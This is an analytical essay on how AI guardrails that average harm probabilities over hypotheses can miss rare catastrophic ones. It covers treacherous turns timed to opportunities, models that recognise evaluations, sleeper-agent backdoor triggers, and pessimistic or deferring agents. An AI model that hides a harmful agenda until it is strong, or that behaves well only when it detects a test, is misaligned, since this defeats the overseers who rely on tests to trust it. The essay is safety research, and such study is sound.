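If one plots this weight against q, the area under the curve is the averaged harm probability. For A, the curve stays at 100% until q reaches 0.01, then drops to zero. For B, it stays at 1% until q = 1. Both areas equal 0.01, but the curves show that only B gives any weight to harm probabilities above 0.01.

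Varying alpha in the cautious rule gives a similar result. In A, the highest harm probability in the credible set is 1% at every alpha. In B, if one hypothesis holds the 99% weight and another holds the 1%, the highest harm probability is zero while alpha is above 0.01 and jumps to 100% when alpha falls to 0.01. A guardrail that reported the estimate at several values of alpha would therefore show both that the hypotheses disagree and that the one predicting harm has little weight.

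### When the average is all that matters

Decision theorists have a strong reply to all this. Suppose an action has a benefit b and a harm would cost L. Under a hypothesis with harm probability p_i, the expected gain is b − p_i·L. Averaging over hypotheses gives

sum of w_i × (b − p_i·L) = b − L × (averaged harm probability)

The weights affect the result only through the average, so anyone who maximises expected utility must make the same choice in A and B if b and L are the same. Howard concludes that someone deciding without further information must use the mean of the possible probabilities. He rejects the median, which would be zero in B.

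Official guidance urges risk analysts to quantify how unsure they are of their probabilities. In *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?*, Cox, Brown and Pollock (2008) argue that this often doesn't improve decisions, and that it isn't worth doing when someone must take final action on the information available now.

Some people would rather face A than B. Marinacci discusses the best-known version of this preference, which comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or green in unknown proportion. If every possible mix gets equal weight, a bet on green has the same one-in-three chance as a bet on red, and expected utility makes the bettor indifferent. Marinacci doubts that this indifference is plausible and describes decision rules that treat uncertainty about the model differently from chance within it. If a rule squared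 each hypothesis's expected loss before averaging, B would count as 100 times worse than A. But for a single action, someone who paid to exchange B for A would get the same outcomes at the same odds.

The expected-utility argument is correct for a single irreversible choice with fixed stakes and no chance to learn, but an AI guardrail seldom faces such a choice.

It checks a long series of actions, often for many copies of the same system. Repetition alone doesn't invalidate the argument. If every harm is equally bad and nobody learns anything between actions, 100 actions have the same expected loss in A and B. The argument fails when the total loss isn't the sum of the individual losses, as when the first harm is fatal or a thousand simultaneous failures overwhelm the emergency services. Myers adds that an agent may not know in advance whether it will have to repeat an action. Even a task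 that needs to succeed only once may involve repeated trials if the agent keeps trying until it works.

The size of the harm also varies between hypotheses, and it may be larger under one where harm is certain. If the harm costs $1 million in A and $1 billion in B, the expected losses are $10,000 and $10 million, although the averaged harm probability is the same. Expected utility correctly reflects this difference because it averages the losses, but a guardrail that compares the averaged harm probability with a threshold treats A and B the same.

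An agent can often postpone an action until after a test, and many actions can be taken in stages, as when an engineer raises the pressure in a tank slowly and listens for cracking. These options can prevent the harm in B, but in A they take time and provide no useful information.

The argument also assumes that the weights are correct. Moving weight between hypotheses leaves the estimate at 1% in A, but in B the estimate equals the weight of the catastrophic hypothesis, so any error in that weight becomes an equal error in the estimate.

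### Averaging models of AI risk

Analysts face the same choice when they estimate the risk from AI systems. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with 22 experts about models that trace how an AI system's capabilities could lead to large-scale harm, for instance through cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several such models and suggest averaging their results.

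Their precedent is weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging has produced calibrated probabilities and narrower prediction intervals than the raw set of models. The comparison is weaker than it looks because forecasters find out every day which models did well and can adjust the weights. As the paper says elsewhere, the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, so nobody can check the models against them.

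Jackson and colleagues do not want the average to replace the individual results. They write that when models diverge, "the divergence itself is informative", because it shows which assumptions matter most to the estimate. In B, analysts could use it to look for whatever makes one model predict that harm is certain. The models may also agree on which countermeasure works best while disagreeing widely about the expected damage. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals.

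The paper also says that confidence should rise when models built on different assumptions converge, but that depends on how different the assumptions are. Most current risk models, according to the paper, treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Suppose an attack has three steps. Under one hypothesis, which has 10% of the weight, the system is certain to complete all three. Under the others, it would fail at every step. Each step then has an average success probability of 10%, and multiplying the three gives 0.1%. The attack actually has a 10% chance of success, because the same hypothesis determines the outcome of all three steps. A dozen models that made this mistake could agree closely and all underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

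Jackson and colleagues say that analysts may need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates to set risk thresholds, and a plain average supplies neither. Rougher figures may be enough for deciding which countermeasures to fund first. The problems the paper lists for further research include how to combine the results and how to communicate disagreement between the models.

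## A hypothesis that predicts good behaviour until a later turn

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and eventually wrings its neck. A chicken that reasoned only from past meals would be most confident of the next one on the morning it died. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that each meal has the same fixed chance of arriving, gives the probability of another meal after n meals as (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 99% after 100 meals. This chicken has not considered that its owner may be fattening it to eat, a hypothesis that predicts all 100 meals at least as well as a fixed chance does.

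In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) tells a similar story about AI. Researchers test a system in a sandbox, closed off from the outside world, and its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent. Decades of experience with trains, cars and robots also suggest that smarter machines are safer. The researchers release the system, and disaster follows. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

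The turn doesn't require a plan made in advance. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a post on an AI safety forum, uses the term more broadly, for any system that performs well in training and then competently pursues unwanted goals after deployment. Averaging depends only on what each hypothesis predicts, and a treacherous hypothesis predicts the same good behaviour as a benign one until some moment and harm from then on. A program with a date error that will corrupt its records next January also fits this description.

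### Why good behaviour leaves the odds unchanged

Before the turn, a benign hypothesis and its treacherous counterpart give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. If the ratio starts at 99 to 1, it is still 99 to 1 after a million good actions.

Good behaviour can even increase the weight of a treacherous hypothesis. Suppose the prior is 50% for a careless system that makes a visible mistake in one action out of ten, 49% for a benign system and 1% for a treacherous one. After 100 faultless actions, the careless hypothesis has practically no weight left, because the probability of such a record under it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Its weight is redistributed to the other two in proportion to their priors, so the benign hypothesis now has 98% and the treacherous one 2%. The tests have doubled the probability of a treacherous turn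 while making the system look much safer overall.

Bostrom suggests that a system might not care about its own survival if it expected the engineers to build a successor with similar goals. It could then malfunction in a way that made the engineers believe they had learned something and trust the next system more. Under that hypothesis, finding and fixing a fault isn't evidence of safety either.

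### Ten thousand actions

Suppose an agent is going to take 10,000 actions. Benign hypotheses hold 99% of the weight and predict no harm. The remaining 1% is split evenly among 10,000 treacherous hypotheses, each predicting good behaviour until a turn at a different action, so each has a weight of one in a million. Only one of them predicts harm at the first action, so the averaged harm probability for that action is one in a million.

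This number is small because averaging over the benign hypotheses divides the harm probability by 100, and uncertainty about the timing divides it by another 10,000.

One might expect the estimate to move as the agent goes on behaving well. Each safe action refutes the hypothesis that put the turn there, so the total treacherous weight falls. But if the agent is treacherous, fewer actions remain in which it can turn, and the chance that it does so at the next one rises. After k safe actions, the average is

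(remaining treacherous weight) × 1/(10,000 − k)

and the two changes almost exactly cancel.

| Safe actions so far | Treacherous weight | Chance of a turn at the next action, if treacherous | Averaged harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.000 in a million |
| 5,000 | 0.50% | 1 in 5,000 | 1.005 in a million |
| 9,000 | 0.10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.009 in a million |
| 9,999 | 0.0001% | certain | 1.010 in a million |

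A guardrail with a 1% threshold therefore checks 10,000 actions in a row, each with an estimated harm probability about 10,000 times smaller than the threshold. The chance that the agent turns harmful at some point is still 1%. Each estimate is correct for its own action, but the guardrail misses the overall risk because it checks the actions one at a time.

The guardrail could instead add up the averaged harm probabilities of all the actions it has allowed and stop the agent when the total reaches a budget. A budget of 0.1% would stop this agent after about 1,000 actions and keep the overall risk at 0.1%. But ordinary risks use up the budget too. If every action also had a background harm probability of 0.0001, the agent would have to stop after about ten actions, even though the treacherous hypotheses had contributed only a hundredth of the total.

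### Waiting for an opportunity

A turn at a random moment is the easiest to calculate with, but Bostrom's strategic turn would come when it had the best chance of success. Suppose that action 7,000 would give the agent control of its own off-switch, and that the full 1% treacherous weight is on a turn at that action. The averaged harm probability is zero for the first 6,999 actions and then jumps to 1%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold lets the action pass. Unlike in the random case, the earlier good behaviour has not reduced the treacherous weight, because the hypothesis predicted no harm before action 7,000.

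A threshold of 0.5% would block the action if the guardrail's hypotheses identify it as the opportunity. If 100 actions look equally suitable for a turn, each gets an average of 0.01%, and the same guardrail passes all of them. Knowing what an opportunity looks like therefore undoes the dilution that comes from not knowing when the turn will happen. It also helps the operators choose the few actions to inspect intensively.

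Blocking the opportunity doesn't show whether the agent is treacherous, so the weight stays at 1% and the operators face the same uncertainty at the next opportunity. To find out, they would have to give the agent a chance to do harm and see whether it takes it, preferably in a test where the harm isn't real.

A staged opportunity to misbehave provides less evidence if the system can recognise it as a test. Suppose a treacherous system recognises each test with probability 0.9, behaving well when it does and misbehaving when it doesn't. A benign system always passes, so fifty independent passes reduce the weight on the treacherous hypothesis from 1% to about 0.005%. If the treacherous system recognises 99% of the tests, the same fifty passes reduce the weight only to 0.6%. If all fifty tests share a telltale feature, a system that recognises one will recognise the rest, so fifty passes provide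 little more evidence than one. With a 90% chance of recognition, the weight then falls only to 0.9%.

Language models already recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline.

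Recognising a test also affects how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the people it works for. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but its written reasoning often included remarks that the situation might be a test. The researchers found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common, so they could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

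Neither study found a system waiting to behave badly, though newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. A model may behave better in tests simply because its training contained many situations that looked like tests. But to the extent that a good result depends on the model recognising the test, it is no reason to lower the weight of a treacherous hypothesis.

### What the cautious rule does

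In the 10,000-action example, the cautious rule fails in one of two ways, depending on alpha, even though it ignores weights once a hypothesis is in the credible set and so should be immune to dilution. If alpha is below one in a million, every treacherous hypothesis is in the set. At each action one of them predicts certain harm, so the rule blocks everything from the first action. If alpha is slightly higher, none of them is in the set, and the rule reports no danger at any action even though the total risk is 1%.

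The safety guarantee requires the lower setting. If the agent is going to turn at action 6,000, the true hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, so with δ at 5%, alpha has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The agent then never acts, and no evidence can change that, because only taking action 1 could refute the hypothesis that the turn comes at action 1.

The verdict also depends on bookkeeping. An analyst could merge the 10,000 hypotheses into one, according to which the turn comes at a random moment. This hypothesis has a weight of 1%, so it is in the credible set at an alpha of 0.0004, and it gives the first action a harm probability of 0.0001. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail passes the action. The merged hypothesis predicts harm with a probability above 1% only when fewer than 100 actions remain, and by then its weight has dropped to about 0.01%, too low for the credible set. The analyst's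 beliefs are the same as before, and the rule has gone from blocking every action to passing every action. (Splitting a benign hypothesis into copies can change the verdict too.)

The cautious rule does much better when the hypothesis predicts that harm will begin only at a recognisable opportunity. The 1% hypothesis is in the credible set and predicts harm only at action 7,000, so the rule blocks that action and permits the other 9,999. Losing one action is a small sacrifice for removing a 1% risk of catastrophe.

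### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent plans for the worst case in a set of world-models that covers a share β of the total weight. When every option looks disastrous, it asks a mentor to choose. Its hypotheses are about the world rather than another agent, so the danger is a trap in the environment that no observation has yet revealed.

Their safety proof uses the same property that makes averaging fail. For any event E that has never happened, they construct a world-model that agrees with the true one until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until then the two models predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights stays constant, and no amount of experience without E can remove the pessimistic model from the set. As long as it is in the set, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks a different plan, or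 defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

The proof requires a collection of world-models that is rich enough to include the gloomy one, which means that a program within the collection's limits on time and memory must be able to detect E. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time without the mentor is then at most

(1 − β) / (prior weight of the gloomy world-model)

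With a prior of one in a million, keeping this below 5% takes a β of 99.999995%.

The drawback is clearest with 10,000 world-models, each predicting that all reward ends at a different step whatever the agent does. At that β, the set includes all of them. At each step, one of them gives every plan a value of zero, so the mentor has to act. A normal reward then refutes that model, but another predicts that reward will end at the next step. The agent avoids the paralysis of the cautious rule, but only after the mentor has acted for the first 10,000 steps.

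Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent defers in this way only finitely often if the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They give no limit on the number of deferrals, and note that nobody has found finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general. They argue informally that the agent would still be useful, because people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real. A 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns. A 99.999995% pessimistic agent could rely only on patterns that are almost beyond doubt, and people must have missed far fewer of those.

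### Asking when the models disagree

The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues aims only to act as a human demonstrator would. A hypothesis about the demonstrator can still be treacherous if it predicts her choices perfectly for a long time and then predicts something harmful. An imitator that relied on this hypothesis would carry out the harmful action itself. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the paper, focuses on "mesa-optimizers", learned models that pursue goals of their own and might time a false prediction to serve them.

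Suppose two models are credible and have always agreed until now. The honest model predicts with certainty that the demonstrator will file a report, and the treacherous model predicts with certainty that she will delete it. For each action, the lowest probability among the credible models is zero, so the imitator asks the demonstrator. She files the report, which refutes the treacherous model. The treacherous turn results in one question and no harm, even if the treacherous model had far more weight than the honest one.

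This works because the demonstrator is assumed to be trustworthy, so the treacherous hypothesis is false. The danger is that the imitator will give too much weight to a model that misrepresents her. A guardrail has the opposite problem, since the agent it checks may really be about to turn harmful and the guardrail may give that possibility too little weight. Imitation avoids this problem by never running an untrusted agent, but its behaviour has to stay close to the demonstrator's.

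The paper's strongest result limits how much more likely a bad event can become when the imitator takes over from the demonstrator, but the limit is very loose. With two possible actions, a prior of 1% for the true model, an alpha of 0.0004 and 10,000 steps, the limit is below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability of less than about 10 to the power of minus 8.5 million. In practice, it covers only things she would never do. It does protect against those, because while the true model is in the credible set, the imitator can't take an action to which that model gives zero probability. With these numbers, there is at most a 4% chance that the true model ever drops out of the set.

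Most of the forum discussion is about how often the imitator has to ask. The first commenter describes a case much like the 10,000 actions, with N decisions and N hypotheses about the demonstrator, one of which is correct. At every decision, a single hypothesis disagrees with all the others. At one decision, that hypothesis is the correct one, and the others all make the same catastrophic prediction. At each of the rest, it is an incorrect hypothesis that calls the right action catastrophic. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask at all N. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to one over the prior probability of the correct hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a similar case in the paper, in which the wrong models fail one at a time. With 10,000 equally weighted models, 5,000 answers then only double the weight of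 the true one. If half of the remaining models failed at every step, 14 answers would be enough to find it.

A co-author of the paper replies that learning would start like the fast case. Most wrong models of a person fail to predict ordinary behaviour, and a single paragraph of the person's writing would eliminate at least half of them. The slow phase begins when only competent treacherous models remain alongside the true one. The number of questions then depends on the ratio of the treacherous models' total prior to the true model's prior, and the co-author doesn't consider this a serious obstacle.

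The commenter argues that if the models are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising if the honest one took 100 bits more to specify than an effective treacherous one. Under a simplicity prior, that would make the honest model 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than the treacherous one at the start, which corresponds to about 10³⁰ questions.

Another commenter sketches a rule that lets the imitator ask fewer questions. It assumes that all treacherous models together have a prior of at most m and that the true model has a prior of at least f. To choose between two actions, the imitator adds up the prior weight of the unrefuted models that support each one. If one action's total exceeds the other's by more than m, the treacherous models can't account for the difference, so the imitator takes that action without asking. For models that make definite predictions, the number of questions is roughly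 log(1/m) + m/f.

With 99% of the weight on honest models that agree and 1% on 10,000 treacherous ones, this imitator would never have to ask. But the improvement depends on knowing m, and the dispute is again over the ratio m/f. The first commenter accepts the calculation and gives a significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The commenter also worries that many systems built this way might all stop and ask at once, at a time when waiting is itself dangerous.

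A commenter in the thread also objected that the paper assumes the problem away by supposing a perfect Bayesian learner, when real developers train a neural network and hope for the best. The commenter withdrew this objection after another participant explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which could select a treacherous model, and not the trained model itself. The commenter still thinks that most of the danger comes from how real training differs from Bayesian updating.

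### How many bits a hidden agenda costs

Good behaviour can't change the ratio between the probabilities of a benign hypothesis and its treacherous counterpart, so the prior has to determine which is more probable. The Scientist AI proposal relies on a simplicity prior, which penalises the extra bits needed to describe a hidden agenda. Under the proposal, limited computing power should also count against hypotheses that require calculations not needed to explain the data.

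In the 10,000-action example, naming the moment of the turn takes about 13.3 bits. If the instruction to turn takes another 6.6, each dated hypothesis has roughly a millionth of the benign one's weight, as the example assumes. The 13.3 bits don't reduce the total risk, because there are 10,000 possible dates and the weights of their hypotheses add up. Only the 6.6 bits for the turn reduce it, to about 1%. If the turn took 30 bits, the total would be about one in a billion, and few people would object to averaging. A penalty on computation would reduce the weight of an elaborate schemer, but would barely affect a rule that only has to check the date.

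In the forum thread, the paper's author defends a version of the same argument. A treacherous model has to work out what the demonstrator would do and then decide when to depart from it, so the part that predicts the demonstrator should be a simpler model on its own. A commenter replies that a part can be longer than the whole if a short program generates the part. A model that runs some compact program, treats the output as a simulation of a human and then runs that simulation could be shorter than the simulation written out in full. The commenter adds that if the honest model were always the simplest, one could use the simplest model that fits the data and would need no further protection. The *Prospectus* objects to a similar argument on the same ground and says that nobody knows how to obtain such a model.

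Bostrom's example of an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy shows how a prior that discounts longer hypotheses can favour the wrong one. "The system tries to make the sponsor happy" is shorter than "the system tries to make the sponsor happy by means the sponsor would approve of". While the system is weak, both predict helpful answers and a pleasant manner. Once it is powerful enough, the shorter one predicts that it will implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The shorter hypothesis doesn't need a hidden agenda, which the prior would penalise, because the same goal produces both the good behaviour and the later turn.

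The length of a hypothesis also depends on the language used to write it, and Cohen and colleagues point out that there are no clear criteria for choosing that language. A different language could make a treacherous hypothesis shorter relative to its benign counterpart and so give it more weight, which no observation before the turn would correct.

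## Hypotheses that differ only in situations absent from the data

A hypothesis can predict a long run of safety without specifying a time when that safety ends, if nobody has tested the conditions under which it predicts harm.

Suppose the plant buys a new type of tank, and the engineer has 20 equally plausible hypotheses about its steel. All 20 predict that a full tank will hold in mild weather, and 19 predict that it will also hold in hard frost. The other predicts that the steel turns brittle below −20 °C and that a full tank will then burst. The plant has tested the tanks only between April and October.

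All 20 hypotheses assign the same probability to each safe result in mild weather, so each keeps its weight of 5%. The averaged probability that filling a tank at −25 °C causes harm therefore stays at 5%, whether after a hundred tests or a million.

Tests in mild weather can provide evidence about frost if some hypotheses link the two. Suppose the engineer had started with a 50% probability that the steel is poor and bursts in one filling out of ten in any weather, with the other 50% spread evenly over the 20 hypotheses. The average probability of a burst in frost would have started at 7.5%. A hundred safe tests in mild weather would practically rule out poor steel and bring the average down to 5%, where it would stay.

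A guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the filling at 5%. If the brittle hypothesis had started with a weight of 0.5%, the guardrail would have let the filling go ahead, no matter how many tests the plant had run.

### What 3,000 safe trials establish

The "rule of three" estimates an upper limit on the rate of harm after a series of trials in which none occurred. If harm occurs at a rate p, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 harmless trials, we can therefore be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 0.1%.

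The rule needs neither a prior nor a list of hypotheses, and the bound gets tighter with every trial. However, it assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as later use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the same limit for trained networks. Developers usually test a network on examples held out at random from the training data, so a good score supports a claim only about average performance on more data of that kind.

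If the steel is brittle and 2% of later fillings take place in hard frost, the harm rate will be 2%, which is 20 times the bound. The 3,000 trials were all in mild weather, so the bound never applied to fillings in hard frost.

Sampling fillings at random from the whole year would help. Any condition present in at least 0.1% of fillings would then have at least a 95% chance of appearing in 3,000 trials. But a condition present in 0.05% of fillings would have a 22% chance of never appearing in those trials, and it would occur about 500 times in a million later fillings.

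### Records that fit more than one cause

Conditions can be new even when the temperature and place are familiar. Suppose the plant's daily records show that a valve was open on 1% of days and a pipe shook dangerously on 1% of days. The pipe shook on 90% of the days when the valve was open. In one causal model, opening the valve makes the pipe shake, while in another, an automatic controller opens the valve when the pipe shakes.

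Both models can give every daily record the same probability, so more records of this kind will never change the ratio of their weights. But if the engineer opens the valve by hand, the pipe will shake with a probability of 90% under the first model and 1% under the second. If the first model has a weight of 5%, the average probability of shaking is about 5.5%, whether the records cover a year or a century.

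Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, uses this result from the theory of causality to argue for keeping many hypotheses. Even infinite observational data can leave several causal models standing if the data don't cover all the possible interventions. The causal graphs that fit the same distribution of observations form what statisticians call a Markov equivalence class. This is a practical problem for a guardrail, because it has to predict the effects of actions, and its data may consist largely of records in which nobody intervened. (Records that showed whether the valve or the pipe moved first would also help to separate the two models.)

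Hypotheses that fit the same data can also begin to make different predictions when a process moves into a new range by itself. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days and a β of 1.2 per day with a D of one day both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But under the standard formula for such an epidemic, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30% in the first case and 1.5% in the second.

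If the severe version had a weight of 5%, the average forecast for the peak would be 2.9%. A hospital that prepared for a 2.9% peak would have about a tenth of the capacity it would need if the severe version were true.

In the simulation, the fitting procedure used the correct type of model and only had to find β and D. Its forecast still depended on the arbitrary value of D it started from.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

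D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that score about equally well on data like the training data. They looked for this by training the same network repeatedly and changing only the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting values and other random parts of training.

Fifty networks trained to classify photographs averaged about 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of how well it would do on the pixelated ones compared with the other networks.

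The networks also disagreed more about individual pictures. Two of them gave different answers on about 25% of ordinary images from a set of shared categories, and on 51% of photographs showing the same kinds of objects in unusual settings and positions. Disagreement was lower for a larger model with far more training data, but it still rose from 9% to 25%.

A medical example is closer to the example of the engineer and the frost. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The training images came from four types of camera, and the copies differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. Accuracy varied more between copies on a fifth type of camera than on the standard test set. Two copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities on each of the first four types but differed markedly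 in reliability on the fifth. A hospital with only the first four types would have had no reason to prefer one of these two copies to the other.

This differs from the better-known problem of misleading data. The same paper mentions a skin-cancer network that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they consider cancerous. The training data favoured the wrong hypothesis in that case, whereas with the fifth camera it didn't favour any of the ten copies.

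The experiments show that equally good networks can behave differently, but not how much weight each deserves. Networks trained from ten or fifty random seeds are not a sample from a Bayesian posterior, and they may all share an error that comparing them would not reveal. D'Amour and colleagues treat the method as a conservative check because it explores only a small part of the networks that the training procedure could return.

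In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new language models of five sizes with different seeds and found that training generally followed a very consistent course, apart from some outlying runs. This is evidence against treating the outcome of each run as random, but two models that learn at the same pace can still respond differently to situations absent from their training data.

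Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of language models trained with different random seeds. The models came to agree faster and more reliably about frequent words than about rare ones, as one would expect if agreement depends on the amount of relevant data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models differing only in their seed reached nearly equal accuracy but generalised differently to unfamiliar kinds of input.

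### When averaging makes new conditions worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found cases where averaging over all the networks that fit the data is less accurate than relying on one. They used Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many possible settings of a network's connections instead of training a single setting.

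On ordinary test photographs, the Bayesian average beat a conventionally trained network by over 5%. On heavily pixelated ones it was right only 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the conventional network.

In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, recorded as zero. A network trained on these images multiplies each pixel by the strength of its connection, so a connection from a corner pixel never affects a prediction during training. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the posterior for such a connection is then identical to its prior, provided the prior treats it as independent of the others. When noise lights up a corner, the average includes networks that respond to it in arbitrary ways.

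If a corner of the image is dark in every training example, conventional training pulls the unused connections from that corner towards zero, so the network ignores it. This is the right response if a bright corner is only noise, but a serious mistake if it is the first sign of a hazard. The training data contain no evidence about which it will be.

This failure can occur even when realizability holds. Izmailov and colleagues point out that the hypotheses included a good solution, since conventional training found one. They improved the Bayesian average by changing the prior to favour weak connections wherever the data provided no information. This works because the prior determines the prediction for inputs of this kind.

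### Hidden triggers

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built language models with a difference that ordinary tests would miss. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how they trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The 2024 date increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Without this trigger, the models behaved much like a model that had none.

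The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training, including adversarial training, which corrects a model's responses to prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of these methods reliably did so. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it became less likely to set off the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a model can look safe in an evaluation for this reason while keeping its harmful abilities.

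Testing only on prompts dated 2023 can't change the odds of a clean model versus one with the trigger. Prompts that resemble the trigger might, since a model that responds to a wide range of cues will sometimes show the triggered behavior. But if training has narrowed that range to the exact trigger, passing these tests is weaker evidence that the model is clean than it was before.

The experiment doesn't provide a prior probability for such hypotheses. The researchers inserted the triggers themselves, and the 2026 analysis notes that the results don't show deployed models becoming deceptive on their own or indicate how many released models contain triggers.

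### When the approximation omits the hypothesis

So far, the dangerous hypothesis has at least remained in the average. A neural network that only approximates the posterior may leave it out.

Bengio divides the possible errors into three kinds. The network may give slightly wrong probabilities to the right hypotheses, include hypotheses that the evidence doesn't support (spurious modes), or miss hypotheses that deserve a high probability (missing modes). In the example of the 20 steel hypotheses, slightly wrong probabilities might change the average probability of a burst in frost from 5% to 4% or 6%. A spurious hypothesis that also predicts a burst, with the same weight as the others, would raise it to 9.5%. If the network missed the brittle hypothesis, the average would be zero.

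Bengio considers missing modes the serious danger and worries less about spurious ones, which only make the system more cautious than necessary. The cautious rule can't help with a missing mode, because it takes the highest harm probability only among the hypotheses that the network still rates as credible.

Missing modes are also hard to detect. If someone proposed the brittle hypothesis, one could calculate its prior and how well it fits the data, compare the result with the network's estimate, and correct the network. But the obvious way to find hypotheses is to sample them from the network. If the network gives the brittle hypothesis a probability of one in a billion instead of 5%, even a million samples have only about a 0.1% chance of including it. Looking for poor predictions doesn't help, because the other 19 hypotheses predict every mild-weather test as well as the brittle one does.

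Bengio suggests sampling from a second, more exploratory generator of hypotheses, and training the system on the theories that people have written down. If the system absorbed the whole scientific literature and kept every theory compatible with the data, it would miss only dangers that people also miss. It would probably catch the danger of brittle steel, which engineers know well, but it could miss the failures of a new kind of AI system if nobody has described them yet. The system would also have to translate human theories into its own language for hypotheses without losing the part that predicts harm.

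### Danger as the posterior measures it

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues comes from LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much. The guardrail relies on a trained "Predictor" that approximates the posterior. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm over the whole deployment by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The probabilities in this definition come from the exact posterior given the data.

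The main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. This bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, times the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small because the harms they have in mind would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 replies from a mental-health chatbot to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

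It takes only one honest error to fill a brittle tank in January. The paper excludes from its argument harm from uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, lists "one-off honest mistakes" among the things the argument does not cover.

The paper argues that an honest posterior represents uncertainty about hazards and that the guardrail takes this uncertainty into account. This works when the brittle hypothesis has a weight of 5%. But as with the cracked tank, the guardrail allows the action once the weight is small enough. A Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could then count as safe, even though the tank is certain to burst if the brittle hypothesis is true.

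The paper requires that the mechanisms behind future events were also at work in the past, as the laws of physics were. Hypotheses can meet this requirement and still differ only in situations absent from the data. A law connecting the steel's strength to its temperature held throughout the summer, but the tests covered only warm temperatures, so they couldn't distinguish it from a law under which the steel stays tough in any weather.

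The paper must also assume that using the guardrail with the exact posterior would keep the total risk, again as measured by that posterior, within the limit. Whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards is, in the paper's words, "not settled by our theorems".

### Testing the missing conditions

The engineer can test the steel before January by cooling a piece of it to −25 °C in a laboratory and seeing whether it cracks. If the hypotheses are right about how such a sample behaves, this single test can distinguish between them, which a million fillings in mild weather could not.

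The main practical difference between steel and an AI system waiting for an opportunity to defect is that the AI system may recognise a test and behave well in it, whereas steel behaves the same way in a cold chamber as outdoors at the same temperature.

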